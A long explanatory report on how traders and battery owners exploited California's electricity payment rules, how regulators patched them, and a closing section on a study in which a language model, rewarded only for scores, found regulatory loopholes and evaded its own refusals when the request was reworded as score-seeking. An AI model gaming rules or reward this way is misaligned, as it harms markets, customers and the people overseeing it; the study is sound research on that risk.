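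The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows one way to look for that person. After a fault on Quoine's platform, automated programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority of the Court of Appeal asked what the programmer of B2C2's trading software had known, because the software always gave the same response to the same input. The dispute was about contract law rather than manipulation, and the court's approach is less useful for an AI agent that can find strategies its developers did not foresee.

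Managers may become responsible later, when they learn how the agent is making its money. Whoever devised the strategy, the agent's owner would learn this from a report like JPMorgan's January 2011 presentation, which showed the profit coming from bid cost recovery. FERC could argue that an owner who let the agent continue after seeing such a report acted knowingly, and that an owner who avoided such reports altogether was reckless. But City Power's trading lasted less than a month, and a fast agent could collect a large sum before anyone read the first report.

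The most useful records would be the goal and limits the company gave the agent, the strategies it tested, its profit from each type of payment, and any warnings that employees saw. An agent's saved notes could also serve as evidence, as City Power's messages did, but they might not describe what determined its choice and would not prove that a person had read them. Companies may also prefer not to keep such notes. Several weeks after Jurco told Tsingas that he had saved their messages, Tsingas called him "an idiot" and told him to stop saving them. FERC later accused City Power of concealing the messages, under the same accuracy rule it had used against JPMorgan. A company that let an agent answer a monitor's questions would presumably have to take proper care to ensure that the answers were true.

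The European Union puts duties on the company before anything goes wrong. Since a 2024 revision, its regulation on wholesale energy trading, REMIT, has covered algorithmic trading, in which a program decides matters such as the price, timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that makes these decisions would be covered. The company must test and monitor the system, set trading limits, and have controls to make sure the system follows REMIT and the market's own rules. It must also notify its national regulator and the EU's energy regulation agency that it uses algorithmic trading. The national regulator can demand a description of the trading strategies, their limits and the tests.

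REMIT also makes intent less important. An order can count as manipulation if it gives a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, even without proof that the trader meant to mislead. An order that holds the price at an artificial level can count too, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason for it and followed accepted market practice. These rules cover wholesale energy, so they would not protect an online marketplace where agents trade other goods. Such a marketplace could write similar duties into its contracts, including a duty to return payments for anything an agent did not provide, whether or not anyone intended it.

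## How did California stop the exploits and repair its rules?

FERC settled with JPMorgan almost three years after the bank began the first of its strategies. CAISO could stop the payments sooner because an operator can change a rule without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. Its fastest remedy came the day after a trade was last used, although its most fundamental one took more than six years.

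### A ban by notice

CAISO banned Enron's cancelled exports in a notice to traders on July 21, 2000. The notice relied on an anti-gaming protocol in force since 1998, so CAISO did not have to wait for FERC to approve a new rule.

The ban ended that trade but covered only non-firm exports, so traders could still cancel other relief schedules and keep the payment. Between January 2001 and June 2002, CAISO paid about $1.5 million for relief schedules that were later cut. Some of these cuts had honest causes, such as a plant failure, and CAISO made a few of them itself. A rule that took back the payment whenever the power did not flow would have covered all of these cuts. CAISO was still considering such a rule in October 2002.

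### Five emergency rule changes

A patch is a rule change meant to close one exploit. JPMorgan's bids prompted five patches in 2011 and 2012, four from CAISO and one from MISO, the Midwestern grid operator. Neither operator named the bank in its filings.

| FERC approval | Operator | Target of the patch | JPMorgan's next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2011 | CAISO | Negative bids and the formula that left out day-ahead revenue | Stopped for about ten days, resumed on April 1, then added midnight bids |
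| May 27, 2011 | CAISO | A practice that FERC's settlement order calls improper but does not describe | Continued its midnight bids |
| July 12, 2011 | MISO | Low day-ahead bids in the Midwest | Used no later Midwestern strategy that FERC listed |
| August 19, 2011 | CAISO | Midnight bids, negative bids and unusable reserves | Bid at cost until February 2012, then used minimum run times and manual orders |
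| October 2012 | CAISO | New bidding practices in 2012 | Ended the last listed strategies in November 2012 |

JPMorgan sometimes stopped using an exploit before FERC had approved the patch for it, because most of the patches were already in force. FERC normally requires 60 days' notice of a rule change, but it can waive this for good cause. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) let the March patch apply from March 26, the day after CAISO completed its filing. The exploit had cost an average of about $270,000 a day from August to February. At that rate, keeping the old formula until FERC's approval on May 4 would have cost another $10 million.

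Competitors can also learn an exploit from a public filing. CAISO sent its June filing, which included worked examples, to every scheduling coordinator and posted it online. It told FERC that the old rule had to end at once because the damage would grow if more companies copied the bids.

This speed left no time for CAISO's usual consultation with market participants. Powerex and the generating company Calpine wanted a wider review of bid cost recovery. CAISO (2011) replied that a wider review would only delay the remedy, and FERC accepted its promise to consult later. CAISO was probably right about the delay, but the March patch was narrow, and JPMorgan found a remaining loophole within weeks.

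The patch made CAISO count all of a plant's day-ahead revenue when it reduced the plant's output in real time. It did not change how the formula treated bids, so the formula could still erase a plant's −$30 bids from its stated cost when the plant delivered nothing above its minimum output. CAISO had limited the change so that other plants could keep adjusting their schedules.

The remaining gap mattered most when prices were low. If Huntington Beach 3 sold 225 MWh at $12/MWh and bought back 134 MWh at the same price, it would keep $1,092. Its stated cost of $8,199 exceeded its day-ahead revenue of $2,700 by $5,499, which would be its top-up for that hour alone, before a small deduction for the buy-back bid. JPMorgan would receive $6,591 in total for an hour that cost about $4,100.

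Under the June patch, the negative bids counted in full. In this example, they reduce the stated cost by $4,020, so the top-up falls to $1,479 and JPMorgan loses about $1,500.

The same patch dealt with the midnight bids by changing how CAISO treated ramping, when a plant raises or lowers its output as fast as it can. CAISO would no longer cover the gap between a plant's bids and its revenue while the plant was ramping down from the previous day's schedule. In a midnight hour with 100 MWh of unavoidable output, a bid of $999/MWh and a price of $12/MWh, this removed a top-up of $98,700. The rule also applied to ramping to or from a self-schedule, which JPMorgan had exploited in January.

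FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) approved the patch, effective June 23. The Northern California Power Agency, a group of public utilities, complained in that case that referring the earlier bids to FERC's enforcement staff had not deterred similar ones. FERC opened a formal investigation in August, but that did not prevent new strategies in 2012 either.

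MISO's patch addressed a different formula. When MISO turned a plant down in real time, it paid

compensation = reduction in output × (real-time price − day-ahead bid).

In FERC's example, MISO cuts the plant's output by 300 MW for an hour, when the real-time price is $30 per MWh and the plant's day-ahead bid was −$15. The plant receives the $45 difference for each of the 300 MWh, or $13,500. It would have received only $3,000 if it had bid $20, so under this formula a seller could earn more by bidding below its costs.

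In 2012, JPMorgan turned from ramp rates to minimum run times. CAISO's June rule did not prevent this, because a plant that had to stay on for 24 hours could sit at its minimum output without ramping. The bank profited by stating its costs at twice the estimate. In October 2013, FERC approved a reduction in the limit on stated costs from 200 to 150 percent of the estimate, according to the legal newsletter Troutman Energy Report. For a plant with an estimated cost of $4,100 an hour, this cut the largest possible markup from $4,100 to $2,050. FERC also let owners include more kinds of cost in the estimate, such as major maintenance, so they had less need for a markup.

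### Taking back past payments

The patches applied only to future trading. To recover earlier overpayments, CAISO argued that it had misapplied the old rule. The tariff had required it to count a plant's revenue for delivered energy, which includes energy delivered at minimum output, but the formula in CAISO's settlement manual had left that revenue out.

This argument could justify recovering only part of the money. In the earlier example with a $33 price, JPMorgan received a top-up of $7,315. It had earned $3,003 on the 91 MWh it delivered, so a recalculation would take back that amount. JPMorgan never delivered the other 134 MWh, and CAISO could count the day-ahead revenue for them only under the new rule.

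CAISO (2011) claimed it could correct the error on its own authority, and it began recalculating payments that spring. FERC disagreed because an operator could fix a typing mistake or a software fault by itself but needed permission to change how it interpreted its tariff. CAISO did not ask for that permission until June 2012.

A year later, FERC's *Order Conditionally Granting Petition for Declaratory Order* (2013) approved the recalculation for April 2009 to March 2011. CAISO put the overpayments at $52 million, with $16.7 million before August 2010 and $35.3 million from then on. About $35 million of the $52 million had gone to JPMorgan.

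JPMorgan had a serious argument against paying the money back. CAISO had published the formula and used it for two years, and an audit by PricewaterhouseCoopers had found it consistent with the tariff. Southern California Edison had also complained in 2010 that the formula overpaid generators. In July, two months before JPMorgan began Strategy A, CAISO replied that the complaint concerned existing rules, which were outside the scope of that case.

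FERC replied that neither the audit nor CAISO's slowness in finding the flaw changed what the tariff required. It also thought the recalculation was fair because sellers would still recover their full bid costs. In an earlier dispute over MISO's charges, FERC had decided against refunds because they would have made completed trades unprofitable.

That reasoning is persuasive for a top-up, which is meant to cover a loss. It is harder on the other generators, which had received about $17 million of the overpayments. According to CAISO, nobody was using the exploit before August 2010, so those sellers had to return money they had received without trying to manipulate anything. They also waited more than two years after CAISO announced the recalculation to learn whether FERC would allow it.

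FERC generally corrects cost-sharing rules only for the future, without ordering refunds. In 2016, it rejected CAISO's proposed refunds in a dispute over how to divide the cost of keeping certain plants available, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects CAISO's Amendment 60 Report for Retroactive Refunds* (2016).

### Limiting what a bid could earn

Some of JPMorgan's largest payments came from manual orders paid at bids of about $1,000 per MWh. In June 2011, CAISO limited what it paid for these orders when it had to raise a plant's output to make promised reserves usable. It would pay the market price or a reference bid based on the plant's estimated costs, whichever was higher. If the market price was $35 per MWh and the reference bid was $45, an order for 100 MWh would cost $4,500, compared with $99,900 at JPMorgan's $999 bid.

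CAISO had wanted a broader limit when it opened the new market in 2009. FERC allowed one for all manual orders during the first four months, but then only for orders that dealt with uncompetitive power lines or certain environmental limits. It found that CAISO had not shown a need to cover other orders, but left CAISO free to offer evidence later. JPMorgan's bids, which cost millions of dollars, provided that evidence.

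NRG, another generating company, supported most of the June patch but wanted the payment limit to apply only to manipulative bids. It pointed out that a plant might be unable to deliver its reserves even if its owner had not schemed. CAISO answered that it could not tell why an owner had bid above the market price. If CAISO had no alternative to a plant, the owner had market power whatever its intentions. FERC agreed, and thought the reference bid protected honest owners well enough.

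CAISO also changed its software in July 2011 to account for how fast a plant could ramp at its scheduled output. In the earlier example, the software would no longer buy 60 MW of reserve from a plant that could supply only 17 MW. But an owner could still make good reserves unusable by buying back the plant's energy in real time, so CAISO needed the payment limit as well.

CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits its limits on plants needed for reliability with avoiding $227 million of excess costs in 2012, almost all of it involving JPMorgan's units. That is nearly twice the $125 million in profits that the bank gave up in the settlement. CAISO, which wrote the rule, made the estimate by comparing actual payments with what JPMorgan had bid. The estimate may be too high, because without the limit CAISO's operators might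 have found other plants for some of those hours. JPMorgan challenged how CAISO applied the limit but dropped the case when it settled.

### Withdrawing a product

CAISO began accepting virtual bids in early 2011 but suspended them at the state's borders before the end of the year. Virtual bids inside California settled against prices from a real-time auction run every five minutes, while those at the borders settled against prices from an earlier, hour-ahead auction.

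Suppose the day-ahead price is $40 everywhere, the hour-ahead price at the border is $35, and the real-time price inside the state is $50. A trader sells 100 MWh at the border for $40 and buys it back at $35, earning $500. The trader also buys 100 MWh inside the state at $40 and sells it at $50, earning $1,000. The day-ahead price cancels out, so the total profit is 100 × ($50 − $35) = $1,500.

These pairs did little to bring day-ahead and real-time prices closer together, because the trader's purchase and sale cancelled out in the day-ahead market. The trader profited from the price gap between CAISO's two later auctions, and electricity customers bore much of the cost.

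Suspending the border bids stopped the paired trades but did not close the gap between the two auctions. It also took away a useful tool for hedging real imports. CAISO kept virtual bidding inside the state, where both sides of a trade settled against the same real-time auction.

### The 2009 redesign

In October 2002, when CAISO sent FERC its analysis of Enron's trades, it was already planning to replace its 1998 market design. It filed the new rules in February 2006, and FERC conditionally approved them that September. The new market opened on April 1, 2009.

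The new software replaced the old zones and scheduled routes with a detailed model of the grid and a price for each location. This let it account for where power would actually flow inside California, which made it harder to earn money from congestion relief that was scheduled but didn't happen.

California also changed its settlement rules. A trader who received $4,000 for relieving congestion could no longer cancel the schedule and keep the money, but had to buy out of it at later prices. That would cost about $4,000 if the line was still just as congested. The trader could still profit, but only by betting that congestion would ease in the meantime.

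CAISO ended Get Shorty more directly, by buying a day ahead all the reserves it expected to need and barring sellers from buying them back. It eventually offered traders a legal substitute for Fat Boy. Its 2002 analysis had suggested letting them schedule power against openly virtual demand, so that CAISO could tell it apart from real customers' demand. Virtual bidding made this possible in 2011.

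Other exploits were harder to prevent by redesigning the market. A trader could still schedule power in a loop by using lines outside California, where CAISO had less information, and FERC continues to screen for circular schedules. The owner of a congestion revenue right still gains when congestion gets more expensive, so the motive behind Load Shift remains.

CAISO also kept two large payments, bid cost recovery and payments for manual orders, outside the auction. JPMorgan began exploiting bid cost recovery 17 months after the new market opened.

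### Costs for honest sellers

Under the June 2011 ramping rule, CAISO ignored the shortfall if a plant's bids exceeded its revenue while it was ramping, but if revenue exceeded bids, it used the surplus to reduce the plant's top-up for the rest of the day. An honest owner could lose money simply because its plant was slow.

To estimate what the rule would cost other sellers, CAISO applied it to 2010, before anyone used the midnight bids. Nine units would have lost a total of $88,000 over the year. Some units using the midnight bids had each collected more than $100,000 in a single day, so the rule was well worth its cost. The new treatment of negative bids cost other sellers even less, because nearly all such bids, apart from those of the suspect plants, came from hydropower and renewable plants that delivered what they had sold.

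The burden of the added complexity is harder to measure. After June 2011, a plant's top-up depended on whether its bids were above or below zero, whether CAISO had lowered its output in real time, and why it was ramping. Honest owners had to understand all of this to predict their income, and traders looking for exploits had more conditions to test. Calpine had proposed calculating day-ahead and real-time top-ups separately, which might have made the rules easier to follow. Powerex complained that the companies paying for top-ups could not see the cost until CAISO sent the bill. FERC was still approving changes to bid cost recovery in January 2025, this time for batteries (Cropley, *FERC Approves CAISO Energy Storage Bid Cost Recovery Changes*, 2025).

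## Why did similar exploits return when batteries joined the market?

Bid cost recovery protects gas plants from losses when they have to start up or keep running while prices are low. A battery has no start-up cost and no minimum running level, and it can change its output almost at once. But CAISO gave batteries the same guarantee, and in March 2022 some of them collected between $100,000 and $240,000 from it in a single day. FERC has since settled with two battery owners over such payments, and with a third owner that avoided providing a service it had sold.

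### What stored energy costs

A gas plant's running cost is mostly fuel, which CAISO can estimate from the price of gas. A battery's cost depends on what its owner paid to charge it, on wear, and on what the energy could earn later. Suppose a battery charged at noon for $20 per MWh, the price at 4 p.m. is $80, and the owner expects $300 at 7 p.m. Selling at 4 p.m. would mean giving up the $300, so the owner might bid about $300 to hold the energy back. The real-time software would not hold it back by itself because it plans only about 65 minutes ahead, according to CAISO's *Straw Proposal on Default Energy Bids, Uplift, and State-of-Charge Management Topic Groups* (2026).

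The $300 is a forecast that no one can check against a fuel bill. An owner who bids $1,000 may expect an emergency that evening, or may be hoping for a top-up. CAISO's payment formula treated the bid as a cost in both cases. CAISO also told FERC that a battery that ran out of energy could collect bid cost recovery, although a gas plant that ran out of fuel could not.

The amounts grew with the fleet. Storage in CAISO's own area increased from about 500 MW in 2020 to 16,531 MW in June 2026.

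### Vista's starting charge

Vista Energy Storage owned a 40 MWh battery that could fill or empty in an hour. Vista sold CAISO two balancing services, regulation up and regulation down. For regulation up, the battery had to hold energy that CAISO could release by remote control. For regulation down, it needed room for CAISO to charge it.

When Vista submitted its bids at 10 a.m., it could also forecast how much energy the battery would hold at midnight. The day-ahead software used this forecast to calculate how much regulation down to buy. In FERC's example, a battery can hold at most 38 MWh and stores 85 percent of the energy it takes in. An hour of charging at 40 MW adds 34 MWh, so the battery can sell 40 MW of regulation down only if it starts with 4 MWh or less.

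On 33 days in the summer of 2022, Vista forecast that its battery would hold 4 MWh or less. But it had also sold at least 36 MW of regulation up for the last hour before midnight, and CAISO's software would keep the battery at around 20 MWh so that it could provide that service. Vista accepted in the settlement that it knew, or should have known, that this would happen.

Because of the low forecasts, the battery received awards for 40 MW of regulation down in the first hour of the day and several later hours. In real time, the software made sure the battery had room for half an hour of charging at that rate, or 20 MWh. The battery started with almost exactly that much room, so any charging left it too full. The software then discharged it, and CAISO paid the market price or Vista's bid, whichever was higher. If the software discharged 10 MWh at a bid of $800 when the market price was $60,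 Vista would receive $600 from the market and another $7,400 in bid cost recovery.

JPMorgan had done something similar in April 2011, when it sold cheap reserves that CAISO could use only by also buying energy at the bank's $999 bid. CAISO responded by limiting what it paid for manual orders of this kind. That limit did not help with Vista's battery, which received instructions from the software, not manual orders.

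Vista collected about $1,485,000 in bid cost recovery, an average of $45,000 a day, and $185,000 for the regulation awards. In August 2024 it agreed to return both sums and pay a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying the violation. FERC did not accuse Vista of manipulation. The tariff required sellers to offer only what they could reasonably expect to deliver, given what they knew or should have known, so FERC did not need to prove intent to deceive.

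### The September 2022 patch

CAISO's market monitor had noticed large payments to batteries earlier in 2022. It estimated that batteries received $13.8 million in real-time bid cost recovery from January to August, and that $8 million of this was for charging or discharging them to protect regulation and reserve awards. On September 19, CAISO asked FERC to end bid cost recovery whenever the software charged or discharged a battery for this reason. The battery would still receive the market price for its energy. FERC approved the change in November and made it effective from September 20.

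CAISO said it skipped its usual consultation because a discussion could have taught other owners how to exploit the rule. At that point, neither CAISO nor the monitor thought anyone was exploiting it deliberately. High bids had innocent explanations, which the monitor warned made it harder to police the problem by watching behavior.

PG&E argued that the patch was too broad because owners could not predict when CAISO's regulation signals would fill a battery. It said owners should at least recover an estimate of their costs. CAISO replied that many batteries provided regulation without triggering the problem, and that owners could include the expected cost in their price for the service. FERC had to decide only whether CAISO's proposal was reasonable, so it did not compare the two. CAISO's answer is convincing when owners can estimate the cost from experience, but weaker for a new battery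 with no record.

A year earlier, FERC had approved a similar rule for requests that owners made to CAISO about how full a battery should be at the end of an hour. From 2021, owners could no longer collect real-time top-ups for losses caused by those requests. The 2022 patch extended the principle to regulation and reserves, but it still let owners choose the starting charge they reported and did not change day-ahead payments. The monitor asked for a complete review of bid cost recovery for batteries.

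### Sonoran's full and empty batteries

The next case began on October 1, 2022, eleven days after the patch took effect. It involved two much larger batteries, Crimson 1 and Crimson 2, which could hold 800 and 600 MWh. Their owners, the Sonoran companies, often reported a high starting charge when the batteries were nearly empty at midnight. FERC found that on those days the reported charge exceeded the metered charge by an average of 480 MWh at Crimson 1 and 426 MWh at Crimson 2.

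On four dates, the companies also reported that a battery could hold no energy during an outage, though the outages did not require this. Because the battery appeared to be full at midnight and had to be empty by the time the outage began, the day-ahead software scheduled it to sell. The companies had bid close to the cap of $1,000 per MWh. If the software scheduled 400 MWh at a $1,000 bid and the market price was $100, the top-up would be $360,000.

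The companies made $2,473,265 on the four dates, 88 percent of it on January 14 and 15, 2023. In December 2024, they agreed to return the money with interest and pay a $1 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the violations.

FERC concluded that the reports were false and misleading, but it did not allege manipulation. One contractor prepared the bids, a second submitted them to CAISO, and a third was responsible for the outage information. The companies' later reforms addressed communication among these contractors, so poor coordination may explain some of what happened. It is harder to explain why the starting charge was so inaccurate for months, even though the batteries' meters showed the error every night.

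Nothing in FERC's account suggests that Sonoran copied Vista. Vista understated how much charge it held to sell spare storage capacity, while Sonoran overstated its charge and appeared to have energy to sell.

### Terra-Gen's outages

Terra-Gen, which owned a wind farm and a 65 MW battery in Kern County, made money by avoiding regulation down, a service it had sold. Regulation down can be expensive to provide when prices are high, because the owner has to buy power to charge the battery. Buying 20 MWh at $300 per MWh instead of $30 costs an extra $5,400.

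FERC's staff found that between July 2020 and April 2022, Terra-Gen avoided these purchases by reporting outages without a legitimate basis or by disconnecting the battery from CAISO's remote control. It paid charges for failing to perform, but these were less than the cost of the power. A vice president wrote that when prices were high "we will leave the market", according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value*. Utility Dive reported that the battery stayed available when CAISO wanted it to sell power, so genuine breakdowns are an unlikely explanation. Terra-Gen gained $681,007 over 262 hours.

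In September 2022, Terra-Gen sent FERC a compliance report required by an earlier settlement. The report did not mention that the market monitor had already questioned the company's conduct, or that the vice president had told colleagues that "we did violate the tariff". In April 2026, Terra-Gen agreed to return its gains and pay a $4.95 million penalty. It admitted breaking the tariff, FERC's market behavior rule and its duty of candor, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions*.

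The penalties created very different incentives. The last column of the table shows how likely a penalty would have to be for the conduct to break even. For JPMorgan, that probability was about 30 percent.

| Owner | Money returned, before interest | Penalty | Break-even chance of having to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | $1,670,000 | $1,000,000 | 63% |
| Sonoran | $2,473,265 | $1,000,000 | 71% |
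| Terra-Gen | $681,007 | $4,950,000 | 12% |

Terra-Gen's penalty also covered the misleading report, so the comparison overstates how harshly FERC punished the trading itself. Still, the penalties for Vista and Sonoran would deter only an owner who thought FERC was more likely than not to catch it.

### Payments for losses that never happened

A battery could also profit from bid cost recovery without misreporting its charge. Suppose it sells 10 MWh in the day-ahead market for delivery in the evening. In the afternoon, the real-time software accepts its $500 bid and sells the energy at the market price of $600. The battery is empty by evening, so it has to buy back the energy it had sold day-ahead.

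Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2024) worked through this example for CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee in *Opinion on Storage Bid Cost Recovery*. They assumed the battery's evening bid was $50 and compared two evening prices. The figures leave out the day-ahead revenue, which the battery keeps in both cases.

| | Evening price $500 | Evening price $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon sale | $6,000 | $6,000 |
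| Evening buy-back | −$5,000 | −$10,000 |
| **Actual result** | **$1,000** | **−$4,000** |
| Bid cost recovery | $3,500 | $8,500 |
| **Total** | **$4,500** | **$4,500** |

The formula subtracted the $500 bid from the afternoon revenue, which left a gain of $100 per MWh. In the evening, the battery paid $500 per MWh to buy back energy it did not deliver. The formula counted the $50 bid as the only saving from not delivering that energy, which left a loss of $450 per MWh. The difference of $350, multiplied by 10 MWh, gave the $3,500 top-up. But the evening bid had no effect on what the battery did, because the battery had nothing left to sell.

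When the top-up is added to the actual result, the market prices cancel out:

total = energy sold early × (afternoon bid − evening bid).

The owner chose both bids. Bushnell and colleagues called the arrangement a "money machine", though it had limits. The afternoon price had to be high enough for the software to accept the owner's offer, and other real-time profits that day would reduce the top-up.

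They also found a problem that would remain even if CAISO covered only real losses. In one example, the evening price has a 75 percent chance of being $500 and a 25 percent chance of being $1,000. An owner who sells early gains $1,000 if the evening price is $500 and loses $4,000 if it is $1,000. That is an average loss of $250, so a sensible owner would wait. If CAISO covered the $4,000 loss, selling early would gain an average of $750. The guarantee therefore encourages owners to empty their batteries before the evening, when the grid is most likely to need the stored power.

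### The late-2024 patch

Batteries received about $58 million in bid cost recovery between January 2022 and September 2024, around 8 percent of all such payments, though they supplied only 1.7 percent of the energy. CAISO first proposed ending real-time bid cost recovery whenever a battery had too little charge to meet its day-ahead schedule. It dropped this plan because the software optimizes several intervals together, which made it difficult to tell when a lack of charge had determined the outcome.

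Instead, CAISO limited how far a battery's bids could affect the formula, using the day-ahead price, the real-time price, and the default bid, which is CAISO's own estimate of the battery's cost. When a battery sells more than planned, its stated cost cannot exceed the highest of these three values. When it sells less than planned, its assumed savings cannot fall below the lowest. FERC accepted the change in January 2025, effective December 1, 2024, and called it "a reasonable first step".

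The patch only partly fixes the problem in the example with a $500 evening price. Suppose the day-ahead price is $200 and the default bid is $220. The afternoon bid of $500 still counts in full because it is below the $600 market price. The evening bid rises from $50 to $200. The battery still receives a top-up of $2,000, down from $3,500, even though it made $1,000 without one.

CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring expected the patch to save little money. Its *Comments on Storage Bid Cost Recovery and Default Energy Bid Enhancements* (2024) showed that real-time prices, rather than bids, had driven most of the payments in the first half of 2024. Owners were mostly recovering real losses from buying back energy their batteries no longer had. Bushnell and colleagues were unsure that the patch was worth the effort, but thought it could at least stop owners from returning to earlier bidding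 patterns. The monitor's data suggested that payments for fictitious losses had been larger before CAISO began discussing the problem with owners.

### Should batteries qualify at all?

Each patch dealt with one way owners could turn the information they submitted into a payment. The 2021 rule covered requested charge levels, the 2022 rule covered regulation and reserves, and the 2024 rule covered real-time bids, but none applied to day-ahead top-ups. In CAISO's *Comments on December 4 meeting and the Updated Discussion & Issue Paper* (2026), the California Community Choice Association, which represents local public electricity buyers, noted a later CAISO finding about these top-ups. Every significant one paid to a battery since 2022 had involved operating limits, self-schedules or outage information submitted by the battery's own scheduler. In each case, the party that received the payment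 had supplied the information that led to it, though some of that information may have been accurate.

*Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2025), from CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, recommended reversing the default so that batteries receive no bid cost recovery, day-ahead or real-time, except in specific situations where someone has shown a need for it.

Bushnell and colleagues had already described situations that might qualify. CAISO's operators might order a battery to discharge, or CAISO might lower a battery's bid to prevent the use of market power, and either could leave the battery empty when prices rose. The software might also get prices in later intervals wrong. In each case, the owner loses money because of something CAISO did. The committee wanted to keep the payments for a few such conditions, so its long-term aim was close to the monitor's.

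AES, which owns batteries as well as the gas plants JPMorgan once rented, agreed that owners should bear the results of their own bids. But it wanted CAISO to design a separate guarantee for batteries before removing the old one, and pointed out that deciding who caused a loss would be complicated. ACP-California, a clean energy trade group, argued that day-ahead top-ups were too small to justify the work. The community choice association worried that new market products could create losses nobody had seen yet, and asked for two years of quarterly reports if CAISO ended the day-ahead top-ups. The association also wanted CAISO to make owners report a starting charge and give them an incentive to keep that figure accurate to within a set range.

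By July 2026, CAISO had decided to work on default bids and a new bidding format first, then use the results to redesign the payments. It planned to publish a draft final proposal covering all three by the end of the year. The monitor objected to this order, arguing in CAISO's *Comments on Straw Proposal for Uplift, Default Energy Outage Management* (2026) that the new bidding format would still leave batteries protected from real-time prices when they could not deliver what they had sold. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers, also wanted payment reform in the near-term package. AES still wanted day-ahead changes to wait.

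CAISO proposed raising the default bid, one of the limits in the 2024 patch, so that its software would be less likely to discharge batteries too early when it lowered their bids. For a four-hour battery, the current default bid is usually based on the fourth-highest day-ahead price of the day. The monitor calculated that the new version could reach 1.96 times that price in the hours before the evening peak. If CAISO raises the default bid before changing the payments, batteries will be able to claim higher costs in the same hours when selling early is most tempting.

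## Do AI agents find and use flaws in rules without being told to?

Trading companies found the exploits in California's electricity markets, and AI systems can now do some of the same searching. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for scoring well under simulated regulations, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered about 61 percent of the fixes that real authorities later made to those regulations. Experiments with agent marketplaces give more mixed results. Simulations of electricity trading mostly show software raising prices, which is a different problem from exploiting flaws in rules.

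### Regulations with the fixes removed

The researchers built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations with known loopholes, including rules on drug patents, insider trading, airline tickets and the NBA salary cap, and removed the amendments that had closed those loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted. The last 20 are the same planted cases moved to invented worlds, so that the model could not rely on what it had read about real institutions.

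For each system, the model received the rules, its role and the way it would earn points. In the airline case, it played a traveler who earned one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second language model, acting as the simulator, works out what each plan would lead to and how many points it would earn.
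3. Training adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write plans like the best ones.
4. The second model writes a patch for each successful exploit, and the patch joins the rules for the next round.

A plan that broke the rules or an earlier patch earned nothing. For the others, the reward was

reward = bonus + rank among the six plans.

The bonus was 1 for beating the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, and the rank ran from 0 to 1. If the best score so far is 300, a plan that scores 340 and ranks first earns about 2, while one that scores 200 and ranks last earns about 0.5. The surest way to earn a high reward was to find something that still worked after the latest patch, and JPMorgan was in the same situation in 2011.

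In the airline case, one plan recommended "hidden city" tickets, where the traveler books a longer trip because it is cheaper and gets off at the stopover. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop, and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten fixes on record for that case.

### How much did training add?

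Liu and colleagues compared this training with three methods that did not retrain the model but gave it the same number of plans, 60 for each rule system. The first two columns of figures cover the real regulations, and the last two give the share of planted loopholes found.

| Method | Known fixes rediscovered | Plans that matched a known fix | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, invented world |
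|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 60 plans | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Retraining | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Retraining did best on the real regulations, but the simplest method came within 7.5 percentage points of it. Even before retraining, the model could describe more than half of the known loopholes when asked for a high score. It may have read about many of them, since all the loopholes and fixes were public. Repeated prompting also used a growing list of patches but did worst, so the list alone does not explain the gain from retraining.

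On the planted loopholes, retraining had no advantage over the best of the other methods, but it did better in a further test. The researchers trained the model only on the real regulations and then gave it the planted cases, which it had never seen. The best saved version of this model found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained on those cases directly. Choosing the best version after seeing the results inflates the figure, but memory of particular scandals can't easily explain such a large gain.

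Evidence that the model found new loopholes is weaker. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8 percent of the retrained model's plans for real regulations matched no known fix, as did about a third of those for the planted cases. Liu and colleagues measure novelty by this share, but they also count a plan that matches no fix as a miss when calculating precision, the 90.85 percent in the table. Some of these plans may be real discoveries, and others may not work. A language model rated the plans' feasibility on a scale from 1 to 4, averaging 2.8 for real regulations and 1.9 for the invented worlds.

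The drug patent case can be partly checked against history. The model's first exploit led to a patch like the one Congress enacted in 2003, which stopped brand-name companies from repeatedly delaying the same generic rival. Some later patches resembled the limits that followed a 2013 Supreme Court decision on paying rivals to stay out of the market, and others resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Those bills were public too, so the model may have drawn on debate about them in its training data.

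### Safeguards and patches

The model's refusals depended much more on the wording of the request than on the content of the plan. It often refused when the researchers asked it outright to "hack this system and find a loophole", but almost never when they asked for a high score, although the plans it then wrote used the same kinds of loopholes.

When asked to review the loopholes it had found, the model flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. It did well on plans with an obvious legal or ethical issue, but badly on exploits that depended on an unclear procedure or on several rules working together, as JPMorgan's negative bids did.

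When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first exploit but still rediscovered most of the known ones. In three rule systems, making the model's plans less varied cut the share of fixes rediscovered from 70 to 57 percent, the largest reduction from any training change they tested.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the real cases to see whether patching would eventually stop the model from finding exploits. The model kept finding them, including 65 distinct ones in the airline rules and 64 in the drug patent rules. But the patches reduced what the exploits earned, and the model set no new record score in any of the five cases after round 50. By the last round, no plans passed in four of the five cases. That could mean the patches were working, or that dozens of added restrictions ruled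 out almost any plan, including an honest one.

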